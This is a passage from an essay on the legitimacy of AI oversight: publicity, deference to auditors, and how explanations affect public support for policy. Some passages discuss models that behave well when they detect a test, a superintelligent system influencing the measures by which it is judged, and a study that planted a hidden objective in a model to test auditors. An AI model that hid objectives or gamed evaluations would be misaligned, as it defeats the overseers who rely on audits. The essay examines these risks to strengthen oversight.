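Eggleston allows that someone could defend publicity as part of a larger moral view. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defends it by appeal to freedom and equality. Power over other people threatens both, even when someone uses it wisely, so good results are not usually enough to justify it. Lazar also wants the powerful to follow proper procedures and to have a right to their power, which they get when the people under it authorise them. People can't hold officials to the rules if they can't tell whether the officials follow them, and authorising power that someone will use in secret is like consenting to an operation without knowing what the surgeon will do. Lazar concludes that publicity is part of what makes power legitimate.

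Lazar gives the example of a town that decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, tells only the people it has picked, and keeps no record. A stranger then orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. She really is a constable, but neither of you can show it. Lazar thinks she has no authority over you, because the town tried to give it to her in secret and failed.

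Lazar holds that an explanation must give people a justified understanding, not just the feeling of understanding. Followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, presumably feel that they understand politics. An AI auditor could produce the same feeling with a cheerful video and a green tick while leaving viewers unable to say what it had tested.

Lazar's standard is easier to meet than it may sound. The powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. They don't have to explain every decision, as long as they could if asked, and explaining how the whole system decides is often enough. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules officials applied, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike, and who authorised them. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, for example, an automated system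 sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. Nobody needed to understand machine learning to see that the system was wrong to estimate people's incomes by averaging.

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. If you were ill, you would choose a drug that works better over one that is better understood. Lazar replies that medicine is special because we can test drugs in controlled trials, have good reason to trust doctors, and share their interest in our getting better. A public AI auditor that gains nothing from letting a bad model through may also have interests close enough to ours. But nobody can run a controlled trial of whether its checks prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, so it has a greater duty to explain itself than a drug company does.

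Lazar also allows some secrecy. An army shouldn't explain its use of AI to the enemy, but it should explain it to the public's representatives in a secure room. AI oversight will need the same arrangement, because a full account of why a model failed a chemical-weapons test might help someone make such a weapon.

He overstates his case in claiming that if you can't tell whether the powerful treat you as an equal, they don't. A landlord who charges every tenant the same rent but keeps the figures secret treats them equally as far as the rent goes, even though they can't tell. They can still object that they depend on his goodwill and can't check it. That is a good objection to secrecy, but a different complaint from unequal treatment.

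### Secret, difficult and incomprehensible

Courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, to help decide sentences. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld this use but required warnings to judges about the program's limits. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that COMPAS is a simple statistical model. People couldn't examine its reasoning because the company that made it claimed a trade secret. Other reasoning is public but hard to follow, such as Rost's example of a judge's 200-page opinion, which a sufficiently diligent reader could still understand.

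People with enough time and training can examine a difficult justification if it is public, but not even experts can examine a secret one. If an AI auditor publishes its methods, for example, a hostile statistician can find a mistake in them and tell the newspapers, which she couldn't do if the methods were secret. Whether the rest of us are entitled to take her word for it is a question about warranted deference.

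But publishing everything doesn't necessarily give the public more control. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that technical disclosure mostly empowers AI experts from private companies, who become unaccountable intermediaries and can interpret the details or obscure them.

Simpler explanations can be a problem too. Pamuk imagines a child-protection program that tells parents what they must change to get their child back, such as moving house or giving up alcohol. The parents don't learn why these changes matter or whether the program is reliable, but they have to obey it because so much is at stake.

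Pamuk would rather have officials justify the whole system in terms the public can understand and dispute. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and in the first month and a half there were reports of 1,400 revoked visas. Publishing the phrases the software looks for would not explain why a post should lead to a student losing her visa, or who decided that it should. An AI auditor could follow Pamuk's advice by stating how many dangerous models it expects to miss, how much delay catching more would cause, and who chose that balance.

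### Rule by algorithm

A justification could also be beyond human understanding altogether. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy* (rule by algorithms), warns that we may be building ways of making public decisions that leave less and less room for human participation. He considers both resisting and accommodating this trend, but doubts that either would succeed without endangering other things we value.

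Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to further wrongs, namely violations of the government's obligations to the public or of the public's rights. Volkov reads Danaher as objecting to the opacity of algorithmic decisions, and thinks this is too simple. Volkov seems right, since hardly anyone minds being unable to follow the mathematics behind a weather forecast, but people do mind if a formula they can't examine stops their disability benefit, because then they can't appeal.

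Volkov also argues that algorithms don't seem to have the obligations that human rulers have, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. He concludes that critics of algocracy need a new argument. Even if he is right about algorithms, the people who install them and enforce their decisions do have obligations. A legislature that replaced the AI auditor's staff with a machine would still owe the public an explanation. The usual standards also still apply in full when people do the overseeing, since Volkov's argument is only about algorithms.

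Rost discusses a more extreme case, a superintelligent system with a limited public role, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions can override it and must regularly renew its mandate. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. Even so, he argues, citizens couldn't judge its justifications, because no human could follow the reasoning that makes it useful.

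Joseph Raz's account of authority partly solves this problem, since people could judge the system by its results. Most of us can't follow a central bank's models, but we can see whether prices are rising. Rost thinks this gets harder as the system gets more capable, because it may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it can foresee and influence the measures by which people judge it. The checks on a central bank can also make up for one another. If the bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question and replace its governor. But all of these checks require overseers who can evaluate what the institution is doing, so Rost expects them to fail together if the system is far more capable than its overseers.

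He may be too quick to infer that we could not understand a superhuman system's reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Mathematicians could check a machine's proof line by line even if none of them would have thought of it. Few political decisions come with proofs, but if a treaty monitor told inspectors where to find an undeclared data centre, they could visit the site to check.

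### Understanding the model and understanding the regime

Danaher, Volkov and Rost discuss AI that governs people, whereas an oversight regime governs AI. People can understand the regime without understanding the AI. Scientists still don't fully know how general anaesthetics work, but a patient can understand that a regulator requires trials before a new one goes on sale and can withdraw it afterwards. People can also understand a system without understanding how it is overseen. A council could allocate housing with a simple points system, while a committee that never publishes its decisions grants exceptions.

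The two kinds of understanding are partly linked. Part of the justification for having an auditor is the belief that a model that passes a test is safe, and it is harder to explain why that should be true if nobody knows why the model behaves as it does. If an auditor used one AI model to examine another, some of the regime's own decisions would also be as hard to follow as those of the model being examined, and Rost's worries would apply to the regime too.

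The auditor's human decisions also need authorisation. Any test will sometimes halt a safe model and sometimes pass a dangerous one, and a stricter test passes fewer dangerous models but halts more safe ones. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss a similar choice in predicting crime. They argue that public reason can't settle such detailed questions, because reasonable people weigh the trade-offs differently. Being able to make the choice well doesn't give an expert the right to make it, just as being good with money doesn't entitle you to manage a friend's savings. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives people equal influence over a decision even if they never agree.

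What people have to understand about the audit law therefore depends on where legitimacy comes from.

| Source of legitimacy | What people must be able to understand | Who must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | What they are agreeing to and what their alternatives are | Everyone the law binds |
| Public reason (Rawls) | The rules and the general beliefs behind them, with the full justification open to anyone who wants it | All citizens |
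| Convergence (Gaus, Vallier) | A sufficient reason of their own for preferring the law to no law | Each person, perhaps only after some good reasoning |
| Service (Raz) | Whether they do better by following the auditor than by judging for themselves | The people who follow it |
| Democratic authorisation (Lazar) | Who holds the power, under what rules, and whether they keep to them | Any reasonably competent citizen, or representatives where secrecy is necessary |
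| Best consequences (Sidgwick) | Whatever it does most good for them to know | Perhaps only a few officials |

None of these views requires the nurse to know how the auditor's tests work. Consent is the hardest standard to meet, because a patient whose only hospital uses the model has no real alternative, however well she understands the law. Sidgwick's is the only view in the table that would let officials mislead the public about the auditor whenever that did more good than harm.

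The Californian who thinks her state can already shut down a dangerous model could correct her mistake in ten minutes, because the law is public. On Lazar's view, her error doesn't count against the regime. It would if officials knew that many people shared the error and encouraged it to keep them calm.

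## Can trust in experts and auditors take the place of understanding?

A nurse who uses her hospital's AI model can know the rules of the audit law and still be unable to tell whether the auditor's tests are any good, so she has to rely on someone else's judgment. Philosophers call this deference, and they disagree about when it is reasonable.

### Hardwig on taking someone's word

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of them, but not all. He argues that if you have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, you have good reasons to believe it too, even if you could never follow the expert's reasoning. Otherwise, he says, a very large percentage of beliefs in any complex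 culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

Experts also rely on other experts. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps a combined fifty working years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number. An AI audit could easily work the same way. One specialist might test whether a model can break into computers and another might test what it knows about biological viruses, while the lead auditor signs the report without being able to run either test.

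Hardwig concludes that a layperson should usually not make up her own mind about a technical question. She can raise objections, but the expert has to judge whether they are good ones. He limits this conclusion to claims for which there is evidence. It therefore applies to whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, but largely not to how much risk patients should accept in return for a faster diagnosis.

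The nurse may trust her manager, who trusts the auditor, who trusts a tester. Hardwig says that such a chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. He also says that the nurse's own reasons are evidence only that the auditor knows what it is talking about, not that the model is safe. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this second claim. The dispute seems partly verbal. A pass from a good auditor should make the nurse more confident in the model, but if a thousand other nurses then trust the same auditor, their trust adds no new evidence about the model.

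Hardwig says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert she suspects of having a stake in the answer, lying, or giving in to pressure from colleagues. These suspicions matter more to her than to other experts, who can check the argument whatever the motive behind it. She can't check it, so she needs another way to decide whom to believe.

### Signs of competence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks trust in experts can be less blind than Hardwig suggests. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and ratings, their interests, and their track records.

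Arguments can help even a listener who can't assess them. Suppose a critic at a public hearing asks an auditor why it tested a model only in English, and the auditor has no answer. The nurse may not know how much the language matters, but if the auditor keeps failing to answer while the critic has a reply to every challenge, she has some reason to think the critic knows more. Goldman warns that this inference is delicate, because a well-coached witness can sound better informed than they are.

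Credentials are easier to use. California will certify its outside verification bodies under SB 813, and another California measure, AB 1405, concerns a registry of auditors. But people who rely on a certificate have to trust whoever grants it. According to Goldman, certifiers approve people who have mastered the methods and facts that established experts consider fundamental. That works well for bridge engineers, but AI testing has few settled methods, so a certificate could show that an auditor runs the usual tests without showing that those tests find dangerous models. A listing in a registry that anyone could join would be even weaker evidence of an auditor's competence.

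Auditors' competence can also fade. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI wears down the skills people need to supervise it. The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. People who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly stop paying attention to what they approve, and experienced programmers start to assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. This evidence concerns users, so it applies to auditors only by analogy. But an auditor that has an AI model read thousands of pages of test transcripts could become worse at spotting what the model misses, and its certificate would not show the decline.

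### What a second opinion is worth

If two auditors pass a model, should the nurse be more confident than if only one had? Goldman shows that it depends on how the second auditor reached its verdict. Let S mean that the model is safe and D that it is dangerous, and let X and Y mean that the first and second auditors pass it. Then

odds of S after both passes = odds before × P(X | S)/P(X | D) × P(Y | X, S)/P(Y | X, D).

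Suppose the nurse initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The first auditor passes 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, so its pass triples the odds that the model is safe, and she should now be 75% confident that it is. If the second auditor is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, its pass triples the odds again, which raises her confidence to 90%. If the second auditor copies the first, its pass leaves her at 75%. Even if the second auditor sometimes disagrees with the first, its pass still leaves her at 75% if it is as likely to agree with a mistaken pass as with a correct one.

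Two AI auditors can make the same mistakes without copying each other. They might use the same public tests, or both rely on what the developer tells them about the model. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, both might misjudge it. So a law that requires a second audit should also require the second auditor to do something different from the first.

When experts disagree, counting heads is a poor way to decide between them, because a small group that works independently can be better evidence than a large one that follows a leader. Pettit (2007), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony*, points to a further problem. If you think you saw a car go through a red light, and most of the other bystanders, who had just as good a view and are just as impartial, say the light wasn't red, you should probably give way. But it is riskier to follow the majority on a set of connected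 questions. Suppose a regulator asks three experts about a model:

| | Can it help a novice make a nerve agent? | If it can, should it stay off the market? | Should it stay off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but a regulator who follows the majority on every question ends up contradicting herself. Pettit suggests that deferring only to larger majorities would do better. Here the regulator would avoid contradiction if she required more than two thirds, because at least one expert must hold all three views that have that much support, and no consistent expert could hold three views that contradict each other. A longer list of connected questions would need a larger majority. It may be simpler for her to ask the experts only what the model can do,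 and to decide for herself what should follow.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can stop a release

A novice can often find out about an expert's interests even if she can't judge the expert's work. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies paid for by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. A reader who knew only who had paid for a study would have reason to be careful. The difference doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were biased, since companies may be better at choosing which drugs to study.

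The Enron scandal is a warning about relying on auditors. In 2000 the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and about $27 million for other work for it. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came out. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors' work, but companies still pay their own auditors.

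AI auditing has a similar problem. The companies that signed the White House Accord hire their own auditors, and METR relied on OpenAI for the model access it needed to investigate OpenAI's agents. That doesn't show that METR was lenient with OpenAI, but a nurse who knew about the arrangement would have to trust METR's integrity more than she should.

Who chooses the auditor can matter as much as who pays it. Suppose a developer may ask five auditors, each as accurate as the one in the example above, and publish only a pass. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes a dangerous model is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A safe model is almost certain to get a pass from someone. A published pass therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only about 1.2, so the nurse should be about 55% confident that it is safe, even though every auditor was honest. A law could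 prevent this by having a public body assign the auditor, or by requiring developers to publish every verdict.

In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. How well this protects the nurse depends again on who picks and pays the auditor. A developer could also release several models between audits, so an annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures, such as how it reports incidents, than to checking any particular model. California's recommendations would leave the decision to stop a release to regulators. An auditor worried about future business then wouldn't have to issue the order, though it could still soften its report.

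In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies admit embedded third-party evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. An auditor who visits once a year sees mostly what the company has prepared, whereas an evaluator who works inside the company could learn of engineers' worries while a model is still being trained. But she would also get to know those engineers, and might not want to delay their launch. Hardwig counts such pressure from colleagues as a reason not to defer.

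A pledge alone gives the evaluators no legal power to stop a release, and a company that lets them in voluntarily can later ask them to leave. What they may publish matters even more to the nurse, because if the company has to approve their reports, she can't tell whether they reported no problems because they found none or because the company objected. It would help if an outside body appointed and paid the evaluators, moved them between companies every year or two, and let them publish without the company's permission, except for details that would help someone build a weapon.

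### A record that others can check

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice usually can't judge an expert's answers, but some answers become easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy have good reason to trust her.

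An AI auditor gets fewer chances to prove itself. If it passes a model that someone later uses to break into a hospital's computers, people may find out. But if it halts a model, nobody learns what that model would have done, so nobody can tell whether the halt was necessary. Under the Illinois law, there won't be any track record before 2028.

One way round this is to test auditors on planted faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and found it. The fourth could only send the model questions and failed, which suggests that an auditor's access matters a great deal. One exercise with four teams is a small sample, and a planted fault may be easier to find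 than one that arises by accident. Still, anyone can understand the result without knowing how the teams did it. A state could run such exercises before it certifies an auditor, repeat them every year and publish the scores.

*Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) describes how British governments set targets for schools, hospitals and the police, often choosing what was easy to measure. This gave schools a reason to pick the exam board with the easiest papers, and hospitals a reason to concentrate on the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest. An auditor whose licence depends on finding planted faults will similarly get good at finding those. The state would have to keep changing the faults, and shouldn't treat an auditor's score as a full measure of its work.

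Penalties have the same weakness. An auditor that risks its licence only when it passes a dangerous model will halt any model it has doubts about, and one that is punished for admitting mistakes will stop admitting them. Punishing carelessness and concealment would make more sense than punishing honest error. But a licence that nobody ever loses gives the nurse no reassurance. Arthur Andersen had much to lose and still approved Enron's accounts, so even a severe penalty may not deter an auditor that expects not to be caught.

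All this checking has to stop somewhere. O'Neill says there is no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians, and that we need trust because every guarantee is incomplete. In *What ought we do?*, a Holberg Prize interview, she says that trustworthiness matters more than trust, and that the aim is for people to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't. A campaign to raise public confidence in AI audits could leave people worse off if the audits were bad.

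She doubts that polls measure trust very well. People say they don't trust the police and then call them when there is trouble. Behavior is better evidence when people have a choice, since someone who seriously distrusts tap water can boil it or buy bottled water. It shows very little when they have no choice, because a patient whose only hospital uses an audited model may seem to trust the auditor when she has nowhere else to go.

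### When the expert doesn't know either

These conditions help find someone who has the evidence, but sometimes nobody does. METR estimates how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, this "time horizon" was 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. By May it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

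A simplified version of the method shows why. Suppose a model's odds of success are h/t, where h is its time horizon and t is the length of the task. Suppose also that the nine longest tasks in the set take 16 hours each. A model with a horizon of 32 hours has odds of 2 to 1 on each and should pass about six. A model with a horizon of 128 hours has odds of 8 to 1 and should pass about eight. So a model that can do four days of skilled work would pass only about two fewer tasks than one that can do more than three weeks of it. The weaker model would pass eight or more by luck about one time in seven. To tell the two apart, METR would need many more long tasks and would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

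People can still defer to METR, but only on what it claims to know. A regulator could rely on its finding of "at least 16 hours" to apply stricter rules to any model that can do a full day's work unaided. If a rule applied only above 100 hours, the auditor would ask METR, METR would say that it can't tell, and no one in that chain of trust would have the evidence. The developer might have better tests, but it also has the strongest interest in the answer.

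A warning can get lost in a long chain of trust. METR publishes its warning with its figures, but an auditor may report only the number, a hospital manager may read only the auditor's summary, and the nurse may hear only that the model passed. The nurse then ends up more confident than METR, even though each person deferred to someone competent. The best protection is probably to require auditors to state on the certificate what they could not measure.

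METR's warning is a reason to trust it, since an organisation that wanted only to look authoritative would have kept publishing precise numbers. In March 2026 it also published a correction to its method that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. But experts can be honest and still not know the answer. When experts disagree, Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend belief if they can, and the same advice makes sense when none of the experts know. A regulator can suspend belief about a model, but she still has to decide whether the developer may release it. The developer benefits from this ignorance if the law allows release unless someone shows the model is dangerous, while the safety group benefits if the law requires the developer to show that the model is safe. METR can't settle which rule is better, because that depends on who should bear the risk.

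### Justifying the system instead of explaining the model

If neither the nurse nor the auditor can fully explain why a model behaves as it does, perhaps the public should ask for something other than an explanation. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and there are good moral reasons for the way its use distributes benefits and harms. Its example is paracetamol, which people trust, as they do anaesthetics, because of the trials and the institutions that approve medicines. Babic and colleagues concede that institutions can abuse this trust. Understanding a system isn't enough to make people trust it, though. A patient who perfectly understood a simple, public formula for allocating donated organs would trust it less if it was fair except that it lowered the chances of anyone who drives a red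 sports car by a tenth.

Pamuk similarly proposes that officials justify the system as a whole, which she calls a system-level justification. They would explain what the system is meant to achieve, how well it does so, and how it affects different groups, and would spend less effort explaining individual results. Her best example is the formula, which didn't use machine learning, that the British government used to predict A-level grades in 2020 after the pandemic had cancelled the exams. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. People could then trace the unfair results to choices that particular officials had made. They protested, and the head of the exams regulator and the most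 senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

By contrast, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about a computer program that helps its staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The county published much of its data and invited outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the program was biased against black or poor families, and the argument stayed mostly among academics. Pamuk thinks county officials should have explained their aims and trade-offs in a public forum where the affected families could challenge them.

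A justification like this would help people judge an AI auditor's aims. If the auditor's stated rule were to halt a model whenever it estimates a one in a hundred chance of serious harm, a patient could argue that the rule is too strict or too lax without knowing how the auditor estimates that chance. She would also know which officials had chosen the rule and whom to blame if it turned out badly.

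But a statement of aims wouldn't tell a patient whether the auditor does its job, since a lazy auditor could publish the same statement as a careful one. The students in 2020 could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, whereas a patient can't see the dangerous model that an auditor missed. Pamuk accepts that her proposal works only where there is a critical public and some way to punish officials. For an auditor, it also needs the checks on competence, independence and past record. If the auditor says that it expects to miss one dangerous model in ten, the public has to take that number on trust too, unless someone else has tested it.

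## Does learning how a policy works change people's support for it?

If an auditor tells the public that it expects to miss one dangerous model in ten, some people may support the auditor more for its honesty, and others less because they had hoped for better. Only experiments can show which reaction is more common. Psychologists and economists have tested how people's support for a policy changes when they learn more about it or notice how little they know. Most of this work concerns subjects like taxes and health care, so it applies to AI oversight only by analogy.

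### Trying to explain a policy

People often think they understand an everyday object until someone asks them how it works. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate their understanding of devices such as locks, write a step-by-step explanation of one, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower, and Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* (Yılmaz, 2021) describes a later test in which people had to fill in the missing parts of a drawing of a bicycle, such as the chain, and almost half got it wrong.

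In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tried the same procedure on politics. They suspected that many people hold strong views on a policy because they overestimate how well they understand it. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax, a higher retirement age and sanctions on Iran. After each person tried to explain how two of the policies would work, the average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

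Their views also became more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured how far each person's position was from the middle of another seven-point scale, from 0 for someone in the middle to 3 for someone strongly for or against a policy. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to back down after writing a poor explanation, so the other 111 gave their positions only afterwards, and their average was 1.19.

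A fall of 0.13 is small, equivalent to about one person in eight moving a single point towards the middle while everyone else stays put. It is also a change in how extreme people's views are, not in how much they support the policy. If a supporter of the audit law drops from 7 to 6 and an opponent rises from 1 to 2, both have become more moderate, but average support is unchanged. A legislator would welcome this shift in a hostile developer, but not in a safety group campaigning for the law.

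The second experiment compared explaining how a policy works with giving reasons for one's position. For example, someone can support AI audits because companies shouldn't evaluate themselves, without knowing how an audit works. Of the 112 people in the analysis, those who explained how the policies worked became more moderate and those who gave reasons did not. The evidence for a difference between the two groups was weak. The paper reports the difference as significant at the 5% level, but the statistic it gives, F(1, 110) = 3.90, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.051.

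In the third experiment, 92 people each received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep, turn down or donate to a campaign for or against a policy. Among those who started with the strongest views, people who had tried to explain the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed their reasons.

### What the replications found

In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) preregistered and repeated the second and third experiments with roughly three to four times as many people. Two replications of the second experiment had 306 and 405 participants, and one of the third had 343. People again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were as extreme as before. None of the key effects was statistically significant.

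In *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2023) report three studies with a total of 5,139 people in Hong Kong. People who described their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions. This might not happen in a calmer place, because Hong Kong had recently been through a bitter political conflict and the studies used more controversial issues than the American ones, but the sample is large enough that the result should be taken seriously.

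Steven Sloman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, later found that explaining how a policy works moderated people's views only on issues they judged by consequences, and not where they held protected values (values they refuse to trade for anything else). A man who supports AI audits because they should prevent accidents might hesitate when he notices that he can't say how they would. But if he thinks a machine must never decide whom to kill, his view doesn't depend on knowing how the machine works, so finding out that he doesn't know is no reason to change his mind.

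Yılmaz tested a similar idea in two studies, of 241 and 250 people, and expected explaining to have more effect on non-moral issues than on moral ones, but it did not. These studies do not exactly test Sloman's claim, since someone can think of taxation as a moral issue and still be willing to compromise on it. Still, the results are a reason to wait for independent replications before relying on the distinction.

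The fall in people's sense of understanding has held up much better, though Yılmaz found that explaining a policy did not reliably lower it more than giving reasons did. The fall may also partly reflect a general loss of confidence. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. After trying to explain how a zip works, for example, people also said they knew less about how snow forms. So a nurse who feels less sure of the audit law after trying to explain it may just be less confident in general, and has not necessarily found a gap in her knowledge of audits. A thesis from the University of Waterloo, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, suggests that explaining both lowers general confidence and exposes specific gaps. People's ratings fell further when their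 explanations had been worse than they expected, but only for the items they had explained.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who have noticed their ignorance listen more carefully to others. In an earlier study that Meyers and colleagues describe, people failed to explain how trade with China affects the American economy and then heard what others thought about it. They revised their opinions more if those others were professional economists than if they were members of the public. The same thing happened if they had instead failed to explain how a helicopter takes off. But Humiston (2023), in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, found that a persuasive argument about a policy changed people's positions less if they had first tried to explain the policy. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, in *I Know That I Know Nothing*, tested whether the exercise would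 reduce people's prejudice against those they disagree with. Their first experiment, with 296 people, did not support this.

People who feel they know too little about a subject may be more willing to accept what experts believe but less willing to follow an argument, though this is a guess made after seeing the results. If it is right, showing the nurse how little she knows about AI would make her rely more on the auditor but would not help her understand the law.

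### The French carbon tax

Trying to explain a policy makes people notice their ignorance but gives them no new facts. In *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, Douenne and Fabre (2022) tested what happens when people are given facts about a policy that the public badly misunderstood.

Douenne and Fabre report that the French government gave up its plan for an ambitious carbon tax after the "yellow vest" protests. They then asked a representative sample of French people about a version that would return the revenue to every adult in equal shares. According to Douenne, this would leave 70% of households better off, but only 10% of respondents supported it. Most expected to lose money, wrongly thought the scheme would be harder on the poor than on the rich, and doubted that it would do much for the environment.

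To find out whether these beliefs caused the opposition, Douenne and Fabre gave respondents information about the scheme and used the resulting changes in belief to estimate how much the beliefs affected support. Suppose, for example, that the information convinces 10 more people in every hundred that they would gain, and 5 more in every hundred now support the tax. If the information affects support only by changing that belief, then half of the people it convinced also began to support the tax.

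The estimates were large enough for Douenne and Fabre (2020) to conclude, in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, an earlier version of the paper, that correcting all three beliefs would produce a majority for the tax. But the information convinced only a small minority, and people accepted bad news about the tax more readily than good news. So pessimism about the tax and opposition to it caused each other.

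The data can't establish the claim about a majority, because the estimate comes from the people whom the information convinced. The rest might still have opposed the tax even if they had been convinced that they would gain from it. Their doubt wasn't necessarily unreasonable. Douenne and Fabre say that the pattern is consistent with motivated reasoning, but also with uncertainty or distrust. A driver who doesn't trust the government has little reason to believe its promise that she will get her money back.

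People can also support a policy because of false beliefs. The Californian who thinks her state can already switch off a dangerous model might like its AI rules less once she learns that it can't, or she might start campaigning for that power. The French study doesn't show which is more likely, but it suggests that many people would not accept the correction if they distrusted its source. Likewise, a developer that fears an auditor will leak its secrets may not be reassured by the auditor's own account of how it protects them.

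### "Because I have to make copies"

An explanation might also win people over without teaching them anything. The best-known evidence comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter asked 120 people at a university photocopier to let them go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

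| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people asked for a small favour responded to the form of the request and paid little attention to its content. When the favour was big, people considered the reason, and an empty reason did not make them more likely to agree.

In his blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman shows that this result rests on very little data. The small-favour groups had about fifteen people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% means that fourteen people agreed rather than nine. Across both sizes of favour, 37.5% agreed with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The difference between the first two is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of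 about 11. Valerie Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports further experiments at photocopiers. People were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt ill, so they had evidently listened to the reason. Gelman notes that Folkes did not reproduce the original result, though she did not use exactly the same wording.

If the pattern is real, citizens and companies would probably react differently to an empty justification for AI oversight. A citizen gives up nothing by saying yes to a pollster, so she might accept that the state needs an auditor "to ensure that AI is properly audited". Handing over an unreleased model is a very big favour to ask of a developer, and its lawyers will read the reason closely.

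### Explanations that come with AI systems

Researchers have since tried similar experiments with AI, because many people hoped that explaining a system's decisions would lead users to trust it when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large the error in an AI system's prediction was. They all saw the data behind the prediction and how much each input had contributed to it. Some also saw a language model's explanation of the prediction, while others saw an explanation the model had written for a different prediction.

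| | Responses | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Right explanation | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of a different case | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |

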